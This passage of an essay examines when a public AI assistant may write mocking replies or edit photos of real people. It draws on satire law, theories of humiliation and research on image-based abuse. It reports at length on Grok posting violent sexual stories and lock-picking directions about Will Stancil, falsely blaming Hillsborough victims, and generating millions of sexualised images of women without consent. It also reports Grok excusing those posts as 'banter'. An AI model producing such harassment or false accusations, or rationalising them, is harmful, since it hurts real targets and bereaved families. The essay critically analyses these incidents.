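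Sometimes the conduct being mocked involves the person's body. If a mayor's campaign retouches his photos to make him look thinner, people can laugh at the retouching. A joke can also use a stereotype to mock it. Myers, who says he weighs 360 pounds, laughs at the film character Fat Bastard because he finds the stereotypes about fat people ridiculous. That defence is harder to make in a thread, where the target is a real fat person rather than a fictional character and can't be expected to find the joke liberating.

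An assistant should also check whether the joke states false facts, though falsehood alone can't be the test. Almost everything in the *Hustler* parody was untrue. A satirical article in the Austrian magazine *Profil* also contained falsehoods. According to a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB (2007), a journalist satirised the nation's reaction to the ski champion Hermann Maier's injury and attributed views to Maier's fellow racer Stefan Eberharter that Eberharter had never expressed. Austrian courts convicted the journalist of defamation. The European Court of Human Rights found that the article was acceptable satirical comment and that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

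Satire shouldn't include false claims that readers would believe. An assistant can have a finance minister announce a tax on daydreams, but it shouldn't invent a plausible remark about a bribe. Ridicule can also be unacceptable when everything in it is true, as in a funny poem about a stranger's real miscarriage.

Another marker is whether the joke goes to the target or is only about them. Counterman sent his messages directly to the singer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that prosecuting repeated, unwanted, direct contact raises fewer free-speech concerns than punishing a single statement for its content. The UK Act's examples of conduct associated with stalking include both contacting a person and publishing material about them.

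The distinction between publishing a joke about someone and delivering it to them partly breaks down in a thread, because a reply that includes the person's username does both. The distinction can also be misleading. A voter who tags a minister in a joke about her budget is addressing an official about her job, while jokes about a schoolgirl can reach everyone in her class without ever tagging her. The distinction is most useful for deciding how to reply. If a joke is acceptable but its target is a private person who has taken no part in the thread, the assistant can leave out their username.

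Repetition makes most insults worse, which is why the UK test requires more than one occasion. But some of the best satire has been relentless. After the American Civil War, the cartoonist Thomas Nast pursued the corrupt New York politician William "Boss" Tweed. Rehnquist quoted a historian who called this "a sustained attack" without equal in American graphic art. Nast was responding to a continuing scandal. The assistant can therefore check whether a new joke responds to something new or only repeats an insult. A single post can also do serious harm, for example by mocking a widower under the announcement of his wife's funeral.

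The last marker is how unequal the parties are. A senator can answer a joke on television, but a shop assistant with sixty followers may have no way to reply that anyone will see. The number of people joining in matters as well as status, because even a well-known singer would struggle to reply to ten thousand people at once. Wealth can complicate the comparison. A landlord may be richer than the tenants who mock him for leaving their heating broken, and still be a private person with no public platform.

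### Punching up

Many comedians follow a rule based on inequality, which they call *punching up*. The Ethics Centre's *Punching up* says that comics may mock people more powerful than themselves, but never people who are weaker. The assumption is that jokes are unlikely to harm the powerful, while weaker people have suffered enough already. *Joke Capital vs. Punching Up/Punching Down* (2024) describes this as the dominant view in the ethics of humour, on which joking about people with less social standing than oneself is a form of bullying. The principle is appealing because it explains why a junior clerk may imitate the chief executive at the office party, and why it would be uncomfortable if the chief executive imitated the clerk.

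The Washington Examiner's *Feeling punchy* objects that nobody can place everyone on one agreed scale of privilege or power. That is right about many pairs of people. A poor white man and a rich black woman each have advantages that the other lacks, and half the audience would reject whatever ranking an assistant gave them. The objection is less convincing at the extremes, since hardly anyone disputes that a head of government has more power than a refugee.

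A joke can also mock people other than its intended target. Electric Literature's *Charlie Hebdo and the Question of Comedy Punching Up or Down* gives the example of the American comedian Stephen Colbert, who meant to attack a football team for keeping a racist name but used Asian Americans in the joke, and they had reason to be upset. The French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* meant to attack religious authority, but its drawings used racist caricature. In such cases, the assistant has to consider everyone the joke is about, including people the requester didn't have in mind.

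The rule also sets no limit on what may be said about powerful people and does not allow criticism of weak ones. A president's power does not make their child a legitimate target. An unemployed man who spends his evenings abusing strangers online can deserve a sharp answer.

When a public assistant writes the joke, it is unclear whose power should be compared with the target's. The requester may be a teenager with twelve followers, but the reply comes from a famous account that belongs to a large company. Almost everybody is less powerful than that account, so if the assistant counts as the joker, it could mock hardly anyone. If only the requester counts, the assistant needs to know how powerful the requester is, and it usually can't. Power is therefore a poor test of whether to fulfil a request, though a target's power is a good reason to allow harsher jokes about how they use it.

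### "A human could lawfully write it"

Some people would leave all these markers aside and let the assistant write anything that a person may lawfully write. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person may lawfully write and post this joke.
2. The assistant is a tool, and it writes only what its user could have written.
3. If something is lawful for the user to write, an assistant does no wrong by writing it for them.
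4. So the assistant may write and post anything that a human may lawfully write.

The argument is appealing because few people want a word processor that blocks insults. It also holds adults responsible for their own words, and it means a company doesn't have to decide which jokes are decent.

A rule that an assistant should write whatever is lawful is hard to apply, because the same post appears in many countries at once and the assistant would have to guess how their courts would rule. American law strongly protected the Falwell parody, but a German court refused to protect the pig cartoons. European judges split four to three on Mühl's painting, even after reading full arguments from both sides.

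Even where the law is clear, an assistant should treat it as a minimum standard, because much of what the law allows is still wrong. Rehnquist called the Falwell parody "doubtless gross and repugnant in the eyes of most", but still ruled that it was protected. He was deciding whether the state could punish the parody, not whether it was worth printing. A newspaper can likewise reject a lawful letter because it is vicious. Writing can therefore be lawful and still wrong, whether a user or an assistant produces it.

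The comparison with a tool also has a problem. Courts protect harsh speech partly because the speaker means it. Rehnquist quoted an earlier ruling that even hateful utterances, if "honestly believed", contribute to the exchange of ideas. An assistant asked to roast a stranger isn't expressing a belief it already held about that person.

The assistant can be defended as a ghostwriter for the requester's view when the requester supplies the point, as in "write a limerick about her vote to close the library". That defence is weak when the whole request is "destroy her", because the requester has supplied only a target and the assistant has to decide what is wrong with her. This doesn't rule out satire written by a machine. On Declercq's account, a work is satire if it is justified to interpret it as setting out to critique and entertain, and readers can sometimes interpret a machine's limerick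 that way. But the limerick's claim to protection comes from a human being with something to say, and there may be no such person behind a bare request for abuse.

AI assistants also differ from human writers in the volume of insults they can produce. A person writing insults by hand needs time and some imagination, gets bored, and posts under their own account. An assistant has none of these limits. At Grok's scale, two hundred people can each request a new insult about the same woman within an hour. A person may lawfully write any one of those insults, but that doesn't mean one account may post all two hundred, because repeating an act that is allowed once can amount to harassment.

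### What cautious rules would cost

Defenders of free expression can accept all this and still object to a cautious assistant, because ridicule often works by being unfair. Rehnquist wrote that cartoonists exploit physical traits and embarrassing events, often in order to hurt, and that political debate would have been "considerably poorer without them". Nast's cartoons would have troubled Tweed much less if they had been polite. A writer Rehnquist quoted thought that they succeeded through their emotional force and that they continually went beyond good taste.

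Fox also defends harsh satire as a penalty for powerful people who behave badly, and sometimes the only one they face, because voters and courts have let them off. He says it reassures people who follow the rules that others have noticed who breaks them. Fox admits that many politicians shrug off ridicule, and may even enjoy the publicity, but he thinks satire can sharpen a feeling the public already has.

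An assistant could help more people use satire. Politicians already employ people to write their jokes. A pensioner who is furious about a bus route may have a good point but no talent for writing limericks, and an assistant could give her some of the same help by turning her point into something people want to share.

Cautious rules would tend to restrict satire of powerful people, because they are best placed to invoke those rules. Meischberger was a member of parliament when he sued. López Beltrán could call Grok's reply automated harassment and get national coverage, while most private targets can't get anyone to take down a post. An operator that wants fewer complaints will avoid offending the people who complain most effectively, so its assistant may refuse to joke about a minister but still insult private individuals.

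Vague rules make this worse. "Outrageous" was too subjective a standard for a jury, so "disrespectful" is too subjective for a model that applies the same taste to every request. Sotomayor warned in *Counterman* that religious and cultural minorities and people with fringe views have the most to fear when outsiders judge their language. A model trained mainly on mainstream prose could easily misread that language too.

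This case is strong, so an assistant should readily write jokes that mock public conduct, including harsh and one-sided ones. It should not refuse because the target is important or easily offended. When it isn't sure whether a joke about a minister's record goes too far, it should usually write the joke.

The case gives much less support to jokes about private people, or about anyone's disability or bereavement. Refusing those jokes does little to protect the powerful, since ministers worry most about jokes on their records. Judging a joke by its subject instead of its harshness also reduces the influence of the operator's taste. An assistant can then allow a savage joke about a vote and refuse a gentle one about a dead child. This still requires some judgement, since people will disagree about whether a minister's drinking is a private illness or a public matter.

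A refusal also does less damage than a court order. The Austrian injunction stopped a leading gallery from ever showing Mühl's painting again, whereas someone refused by an assistant can still write the joke themselves and post it straight away. This argument would be weaker if people came to write most of their posts with a few companies' assistants, because the same refusal would then apply to almost everyone.

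### One politician, three requests

Suppose a member of parliament promised to protect village bus routes and has just voted to cut their funding. He has a stammer, and his daughter died two years ago. Three users tag the assistant under his post about the vote. One asks for a joke about the vote, another for one about his stammer and the third for one about his daughter.

American law would probably protect all three jokes, as long as none contains a false factual claim made with actual malice. All three also punch up, because their target has more power than the people requesting them.

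The assistant can easily write a joke about an official's vote to cut a bus service. It might describe him waiting in the rain for the bus he abolished, and the joke can be as harsh as the user likes. The assistant should check that he did vote for the cut, and it shouldn't invent a quotation that someone might believe. It doesn't matter that the reply reaches him directly, because he is an official and the joke is about his job. If dozens of people in the thread have already asked for bus jokes, the assistant can ask the next person for a new angle.

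An assistant should decline to mock a member of parliament's stammer. The joke has no other subject, and holding office doesn't make a disability a political matter. The requester may have a better complaint, for example that he dodged every question about the buses, and the assistant can offer to write about that. The case is harder if he once mocked an opponent's stammer, because he chose to do that and users can laugh at his hypocrisy. The assistant can still write that joke without imitating the way he speaks.

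The assistant should also decline the joke about his daughter, whether the wording is crude or clever. It should do so briefly, without repeating the request under his post. But if he has cited her death in speeches for a road-safety bill, he has made it part of a public argument that people must be able to answer. The assistant can help a user argue bluntly, without joking about her death, that one terrible accident doesn't show the bill would prevent others, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

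## Humiliation and the effect of an audience

A joke about the politician's dead daughter would hurt him even if a stranger told it to him in private. When it appears under his post about the bus vote, his constituents, colleagues and surviving family can also see him being mocked. Most people would call that humiliating. Philosophers disagree about what humiliation is, and the disagreement affects what an assistant should check before it replies.

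### A sound reason or an actual injury

The best-known account of humiliation comes from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. In *The Decent Society* (1996), he defines it as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. The person doesn't have to feel humiliated. A servant may have a sound reason but be too used to his master's contempt to notice it. Feeling humiliated is also not enough. A professor may feel humiliated when a student politely corrects a date, although he has no sound reason to.

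Margalit uses "self-respect" to mean the respect people owe themselves simply for being human. It differs from self-esteem, which depends on their achievements. His main examples of humiliation include treating people as animals or objects and taking away their control over themselves. A picture of a commenter on all fours in a dog collar closely fits these examples.

Margalit anticipated the Stoic objection that if self-respect rests on being human, no bully can take it away, so a bully's contempt is no reason to think it has been injured. His answer, roughly, is that people can't sustain a sense of their own human worth entirely alone, because it depends partly on how others treat them.

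Statman (2000), in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, considers accounts of humiliation based on human dignity too philosophical and too far from psychological reality. In his view, humiliation is an actual threat to, or fall in, a person's self-respect, which is a psychological state. This has the advantage of explaining humiliation without first settling what gives human beings their special worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no settled agreement even on what respect is.

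On Statman's account, a girl whose classmates laugh at her shoes until she can't face school has clearly been humiliated. Margalit would first have to decide whether jokes about shoes give her a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. But a rule based on Statman's account would give the most protection to the people who are most easily hurt, including a finance minister who can't bear accurate jokes about his budget, and hardly any to a woman who has learned to shrug off abuse.

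An assistant can't observe a target's feelings, especially before it has posted anything, but it can check whether the target would have good reason to take its draft reply as a denial of respect. Margalit's test is therefore better for deciding whether to reply. Statman's is more useful after the reply has been posted. If a private person tells the operator that a joke has hurt her badly, the operator should delete it without making her prove that her reaction was reasonable.

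### Embarrassment and insult

Embarrassment is milder than humiliation and usually passes. Burton (2014), in *Why Humiliation Is Worse Than Death*, explains the difference in terms of *status claims*, such as the claim to be a competent cook or an honest colleague. An embarrassed person can soon recover the claim. Humiliation calls into question the victim's authority to make such claims at all, and often leaves the victim speechless.

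Suppose a man posts a chart with the wrong units and another user asks the assistant to check it. If the assistant points out the mistake, he may be embarrassed, but he can post a corrected chart. If it adds that nobody should listen to someone this stupid, correcting the chart won't help him. Burton advises critics to dispute people's claims without denying their standing to make them. The assistant can follow this advice without knowing anything about the man, because it only has to check its own reply for attacks on his standing.

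An insult expresses contempt, but people often laugh off insults from strangers, especially when nobody else hears them. A reply can also humiliate someone without insulting them. If a user asked an assistant to list, in a neutral tone, every job a named man has lost, the list could humiliate him, and a check for abusive language would miss it.

### A target who never sees the post

Suppose a teacher has no account on the platform. One of her pupils asks the assistant to describe her as a farm animal, the class passes the reply around, and nobody tells her.

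On Margalit's account, she has a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, though she doesn't know it. On Statman's account, her self-respect hasn't fallen, and calling it under "actual" threat because any pupil could show her the post tomorrow stretches the word. Ordinary speakers might also hesitate to say that the post had humiliated her.

A teacher can lose standing with her pupils when they read a post degrading her, even if she never reads it. They may snigger when she comes in, and she may find it harder to keep order without knowing why. An assistant therefore can't make a degrading reply acceptable by leaving out the target's username, because her pupils can still read the reply even if she isn't notified.

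### What an audience adds

Someone insulted in a private message can pretend it never happened. In a public thread, the target knows that other people have read the insult, and they know that she knows. They can also see whether she responds, and may judge her either way.

A future employer or a new boyfriend may also find the post years later by searching for her name. Deleting it helps only if nobody has already taken a screenshot.

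When an assistant fulfils an abusive request in public, it shows every reader that the request works and roughly how to word it. Someone who would never have thought of asking can copy the request within seconds, or ask for something harsher to get a bigger laugh. In a private chat, other people would learn of the request only if the requester told them.

Alice Marwick, who studies social media, has examined why so many people join in. For *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* (2021), she drew on interviews with 28 people who had experienced harassment and nine who worked on trust and safety at social platforms. *Networked harassment* is harassment by many members of a social network or online community. Marwick describes how it often develops:

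1. A member accuses the target of breaking one of the community's moral norms.
2. The accusation spreads and provokes outrage.
3. Other members send the target hostile messages, which also show the community that they share its values.
4. The target often responds by saying less in public.

This helps explain why harassers can think well of themselves. Each may send only one message and regard it as deserved criticism, while the target receives hundreds.

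Marwick's evidence has limits. She interviewed targets and platform staff rather than the people who sent the messages, so her account of the senders' motives is partly inference. Twenty-eight interviews can show how harassment works but not how common it is. Her research also concerns messages that people wrote without an AI assistant's help.

A public assistant could make each stage easier. It can supply the accusation, as Grok did when it wrongly identified a woman in a video and said she was celebrating children's deaths. It can also write the hostile messages for participants. It is less likely to spread the accusation by itself, since most of its replies get few views.

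### Will Stancil, July 2025

Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political analyst who ran for the state House in 2024, is known for arguing with racist accounts on X. On 8 July 2025, users asked Grok for violent sexual stories about him, and Grok posted them publicly. It also explained how to pick the lock on his front door, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). By the end of the day, Stancil had counted hundreds of such posts.

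Stancil asked Grok why it would write things that it had refused to write two days earlier. Grok replied that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed back the woke filters", and suggested that if this stung, he should reflect on why. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI had changed the system prompt that weekend. It had added an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. NPR reports that xAI removed the instruction on the Tuesday, the day of the posts about Stancil.

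That instruction doesn't explain much, because a rape fantasy isn't a claim that anyone could substantiate. The lines about matching a thread's tone are a more likely cause, since the people asking had set a violent tone. xAI also blamed those lines for that week's offensive replies.

Grok stopped posting text that afternoon. X eventually deleted the worst posts, but Stancil had already taken screenshots, and he said he was considering legal action. xAI later published a long apology for Grok's violent and antisemitic posts, according to the broadcaster KRDO (2026).

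Stancil wasn't much troubled by Grok itself, telling The Minnesota Star Tribune, "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot." He worried about the people making the requests, who he said couldn't get enough and kept pushing for new extremes in "a mob atmosphere". Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. Directions for entering Stancil's house would have been dangerous even if nobody had laughed at them and he had never read them.

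On Statman's account, it isn't clear that the stories humiliated Stancil, because he didn't describe any loss of self-respect. On Margalit's account, they plainly humiliated him, since they presented him as a body for other people to abuse. The case supports having an assistant apply Margalit's test before posting, because an assistant that took account of Stancil's toughness would have had a reason to write more.

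The episode only partly fits Marwick's account. Stancil had opposed what many of these users believed, and attacking him was a way to show which side they were on. But the attacks didn't have the usual effect of silencing the target, at least at first. He told the newspaper he would stay on X because politicians and journalists still used it and he wanted to raise the alarm.

### "Vulgar" posts about football disasters, March 2026

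In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" posts about religions, football clubs and other subjects. On the evening of Saturday 7 March, one user asked for one about Liverpool FC, especially its fans. According to JOE, the user reminded Grok to include the Hillsborough and Heysel disasters and told it not to hold back.

Grok's post blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, which led to the deaths of 97 of them. Police had also blamed the fans, but the families campaigned for decades, and in 2016 new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed and that the fans' behaviour had not contributed to the disaster.

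Other Grok posts mocked the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players. Inside World Football's *Grok's offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reports that Grok also wrote about the death of Liverpool forward Diogo Jota in a car crash in July 2025. An account with Celtic branding got Grok to blame the rival Glasgow club Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) also describes replies full of racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism.

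Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X about the posts. Sports Illustrated's *'Sickening, Irresponsible'—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* reported that the clubs had got them taken down, but Inside World Football could still see some of them on 9 March. The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It added that chatbots that let users share content are covered by the Online Safety Act and must prevent illegal content, including hatred and abuse.

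On the same day, members of parliament questioned Wifredo Fernández, a government affairs executive at X. According to Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026), he accepted that some responses had been unacceptable and said that X had acted on them and its engineers were investigating. Harris had already noticed that some requests for "vulgar" comments were getting no answer, which may mean that xAI had blocked certain words. That would be a crude remedy, because it would block a request for a rude limerick about a referee while allowing a politely worded request to blame the dead.

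When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that it wasn't hate speech under UK law, because hate speech concerns characteristics such as race and religion. "Football club fans aren't protected," it wrote. Grok was right that those laws don't protect football fans, but by the same standard its posts about Islam and Hinduism were more serious.

The reply also left out other laws. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, confirmed in 2023 that abuse about football tragedies can be a public order offence. The CPS's *Everton fan sentenced after mocking Munich air disaster* (2024) reports that an Everton supporter mocked the disaster with a hand gesture at a match in March 2024. He admitted a public order offence that involves intending to harass, alarm or distress people, and the court gave him a conditional discharge and banned him from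 matches for three years. Another man wore a shirt with the number 97 and the words "Not Enough" at the 2023 FA Cup final. The Premier League reports that he received a four-year ban and a £1,000 fine.

Both men did this in front of a stadium crowd, but the CPS (2023) also mentions a man who received a suspended prison sentence for sending antisemitic tweets and offensive tweets about Hillsborough. When users raised such prosecutions, Grok replied that its post was a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter" and so had a different context. The Everton fan's offence required intent, which is hard to attribute to a model. But that distinction doesn't make the post less hurtful to a bereaved family, and a false accusation isn't banter just because a user requested it.

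### Groups and the dead

Liverpool has millions of supporters, and a joke about how they sing lowers nobody's standing. The Hillsborough post was also nominally about Liverpool fans in general, but it accused the people who were in the ground that day, so each survivor can say it is about them. One survivor, Ian Byrne, is now a Liverpool MP and spoke publicly about the damage such posts do. When a request names a large group, the assistant should therefore check whether the subject matter singles out a smaller one.

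The Hillsborough claim is also humiliating in Burton's sense. The survivors and families had to fight for the right to be believed about the disaster, and the post denied them that right again. To repair that, X would need to correct the false claim as well as apologise for bad taste.

In 1985, 39 people, most of them Italian, died at Heysel stadium in Brussels after Liverpool supporters charged at a neighbouring section. A Belgian court later convicted 14 Liverpool supporters of manslaughter. An assistant can state these facts when someone asks, and people can criticise those supporters harshly. But turning the deaths into a joke about a rival club is cruel even if its facts are correct, because the victims' families may read it.

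A post about Jota can't humiliate him under Statman's definition, because he is dead and has no self-respect to lose. Under Margalit's, one could say that the post treats his death as a toy, but he can no longer have a reason to consider himself humiliated. The post can still hurt his widow, his three children and his friends. "Grief" describes this harm better than "humiliation", although a child whose classmates repeat the joke could suffer both. The Crown Prosecution Service likewise stresses the effect of tragedy abuse on the bereaved.

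Relatives can't have a veto over everything people say about the dead, or nobody could criticise a dead prime minister. As with living targets, the joke's subject matters most. A user can mock the prime minister's record on the day of his funeral, but Jota's death involved no conduct to criticise. Such jokes become less painful as the people who remember die, but this happens slowly, and a child who lost a father at Munich in 1958 could be 70 today.

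An insult to a religion doesn't single out a smaller group of believers. Margalit argues that rejecting a group can humiliate its members if belonging to it shapes who they are, and a faith more plausibly does that than a taste in films. People must be free to reject a religion and laugh at it, so the argument can't protect every doctrine from jokes, but it does count against replies that treat the believers themselves as vermin or fools.

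### "Nobody takes a prompted bot seriously"

Some people will say that none of this matters much when a bot wrote the words, because readers can see that a user asked for abuse and that the assistant would have written the same about anybody. The reply is therefore no evidence about the target. Stancil's comment about the robot seems to support this view.

The objection is partly right. The stories Grok invented on request probably convinced nobody that Stancil had done anything wrong. Observers may also judge machines less harshly. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) found that people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, largely because they were less inclined to attribute it to prejudice. However, outrage also moves bystanders to defend someone, so a target may have fewer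 allies in the thread if bystanders feel less of it.

A message can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it. When pupils stick a "kick me" note on a boy's back, nobody thinks he wants to be kicked. The note humiliates him because everyone is laughing and he is the last to know. Margalit thought that only human beings can humiliate. Even on that view, a public assistant's replies can be humiliating, because people request them, share them and ask for worse ones.

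The objection is weakest for factual claims. On the day of the Liverpool post, Musk wrote on X, "Only Grok speaks the truth." Users ask the same account to check facts, and many people once believed the accusation about Hillsborough. A reader who sees a screenshot without the request cannot tell that someone asked for the abuse.

Laboratory research suggests that knowing an insult comes from a machine doesn't remove the pain. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson had people play an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. The excluded players reported lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging, and it made little difference whether they thought they were playing with people or a computer. In a second experiment, telling participants that the other players were only following a script didn't protect them either.

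Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) tested spoken put-downs in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game*. Forty people played a strategy game against a humanoid robot that either praised or belittled them. The people it belittled played worse, although some participants understood that programmers had chosen its words.

Both experiments tested mild slights in a laboratory, and being left out of a game isn't the same as reading a degrading story about oneself. Neither compared the same public insult from a person and from an assistant, so the insult may still hurt somewhat less when it comes from an assistant. A small difference per insult would matter little to someone who receives hundreds in a day, and it wouldn't reduce the number of people who asked for them.

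## Sexualised depictions without consent

A user can degrade someone in a public thread by asking the assistant to edit their photo. A sexualised edit made without that person's consent is non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII) as soon as the model generates it, even if it stays in a private chat.

An assistant can sexualise an ordinary portrait without showing nudity, by swapping a jumper for a fetish costume, making a dress see-through, moving the body into a suggestive pose, or adding water or a stranger's embrace. Users often ask for these changes in small steps. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes an exchange in which Grok put a young woman from a mirror selfie into a flesh-coloured two-piece, and the requester then asked for a smaller and more transparent one. Grok didn't appear to answer the second request. Each edit changes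 little from the one before, so the assistant should compare the requested result with the original photo.

A list of banned garments can't replace that comparison. A woman who posts a photo of herself in a bikini on a beach has chosen how to appear, and a stranger who makes an image of her wearing the same bikini at her graduation takes that choice from her. Nakedness isn't always sexual, as medical textbooks and cartoons of the emperor's new clothes show.

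### What victims describe

The best evidence on how such abuse affects people predates Grok. For *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of *image-based sexual abuse*, which means creating or sharing nude or sexual images of someone without consent, or threatening to share them. They spoke to 25 people each from the UK, Australia and New Zealand between November 2017 and July 2018. Sixty-seven were women and 51 were under 30.

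The researchers grouped the harms under five headings: social rupture, constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. *Social rupture* means a break that divides a person's life into before and after. One woman changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people wouldn't recognise her. *Constancy* means that the abuse never ends, because anybody might find or repost the pictures at any time. One man said he checked his phone so often that his work suffered. Many victims withdrew from friends and family, and some shut down their online profiles.

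Only a very small number of the 75 people had been victims of digitally altered images, so applying these findings to AI edits takes some inference. The form of the abuse didn't determine how badly it hurt people, which is a reason to expect similar harm from AI edits. But a leaked nude photo also reveals what the person's body really looks like, whereas an AI model invents the body.

On New Year's Eve 2025, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day users asked Grok to put her in a bikini, and soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X. When she protested there, copycats asked Grok for even more explicit pictures. She told Reuters that she felt "shame for a body that is not even mine". Her account is evidence that a fake can hurt someone who knows it is fake, though it doesn't show how common this reaction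 is.

Getting the pictures removed can also be hard. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X in which Qiwei and colleagues reported images as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. But X quickly removed images that they reported for breach of copyright.

McGlynn and colleagues distinguish the wrong of making or sharing a sexualised picture without consent from any harm that follows. The act violates a person's dignity, privacy and sexual autonomy even if it doesn't upset her. The researchers warn that if the law required both wrong and harm, people would expect victims to react in a particular way. As with humiliation, an assistant can recognise the wrong without predicting how the target will feel.

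Surveys suggest that most people share this view. *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 people in the United States how they would feel about deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such images and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of people who only looked for them. *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024) found that its more than 16,000 respondents, especially women, generally considered such imagery harmful. Of these respondents, 2.2% said they had been victims and 1.8% admitted to this kind of behaviour.

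Both surveys predate the wave of requests to Grok, so they can't show whether seeing such pictures every day has changed people's views. People may also object more strongly to depictions of sexual acts than to a bikini edit. Still, a public assistant makes and shares the picture in a single reply, and Brigham's respondents objected to both.

### The Grok image episode

The first reports came in May 2025, when Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed that X users were replying to women's photos and asking Grok to undress the women. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025) brought the practice to wider attention. Newcombe reported for Gizmodo that Grok refused to make the women fully nude but posted pictures of them in lingerie or bikinis. Later that month, Grok began to decline these requests, according to Digital Camera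 World's *Remove her clothes*. Grok could therefore recognise at least the most direct requests seven months before the surge.

That summer, xAI added a "spicy mode" for sexual content to its separate Grok app. In August, campaign groups warned the company that people could easily use its image generator to undress others. In late December, X added a button for editing images, and many complaints followed, DW reported.

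Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Musk's post probably helped, but the editing feature was only about two days old, so interest might have grown quickly without him. On 2 January he responded to the trend with laughing emojis.

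On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, although NPR found that other users could still make a few bikini pictures before X prompted them to subscribe. On 14 January, X said it had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Its limit on generating images was narrower. X said it would block the generation of pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where such pictures are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Generation can start from a name instead of an existing photo, so the announcement offered less protection to people whose likeness an AI model can produce without one.

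The restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from more than half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok, while mostly ignoring requests for bikinis, still posted images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so strangers could continue to get revealing images of them.

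The restrictions also didn't cover the Grok website and app, where AI Forensics found that users could make far more explicit images, including full nudity. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes later tests in which Grok sometimes complied even when journalists told it that the person hadn't consented. In June 2026, the magazine Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The pictures disappeared shortly afterwards. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the dispute over the company's safeguards continued in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued.

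### Estimates of the surge

Reuters made the smallest count, but it was the only one from the surge to include failed requests. Its reporters reviewed public requests made to Grok in a ten-minute period around midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January. They found 102 attempts to put people in photos into bikinis, most of them aimed at young women. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, or about 27% altogether. Ten minutes at the height of a craze can't represent a whole day, and the reporters couldn't immediately establish who most of the women were or how old they were. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so nobody can repeat the count.

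*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports AI Forensics' study of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. A Google AI model examined the images and found that 53% contained people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed these proportions, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The collection wasn't exhaustive and ended just as the surge began. The "minimal attire" category also includes people who were already dressed that way in the original photo, such as swimmers.

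The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. TechSpot reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour on the other leading websites for such content. Other estimates for the same period are similar, though a single day may not be typical.

Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, got the total of 4.4 million images from a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. At least 41% of the images appeared to be sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million in nine days, roughly 8,300 an hour.

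The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images, which gave an estimate of about three million sexualised images. This is much higher than the newspaper's estimate, mainly because it includes men and children. For women alone, The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives almost two million, close to the 1.8 million that Conger and colleagues found.

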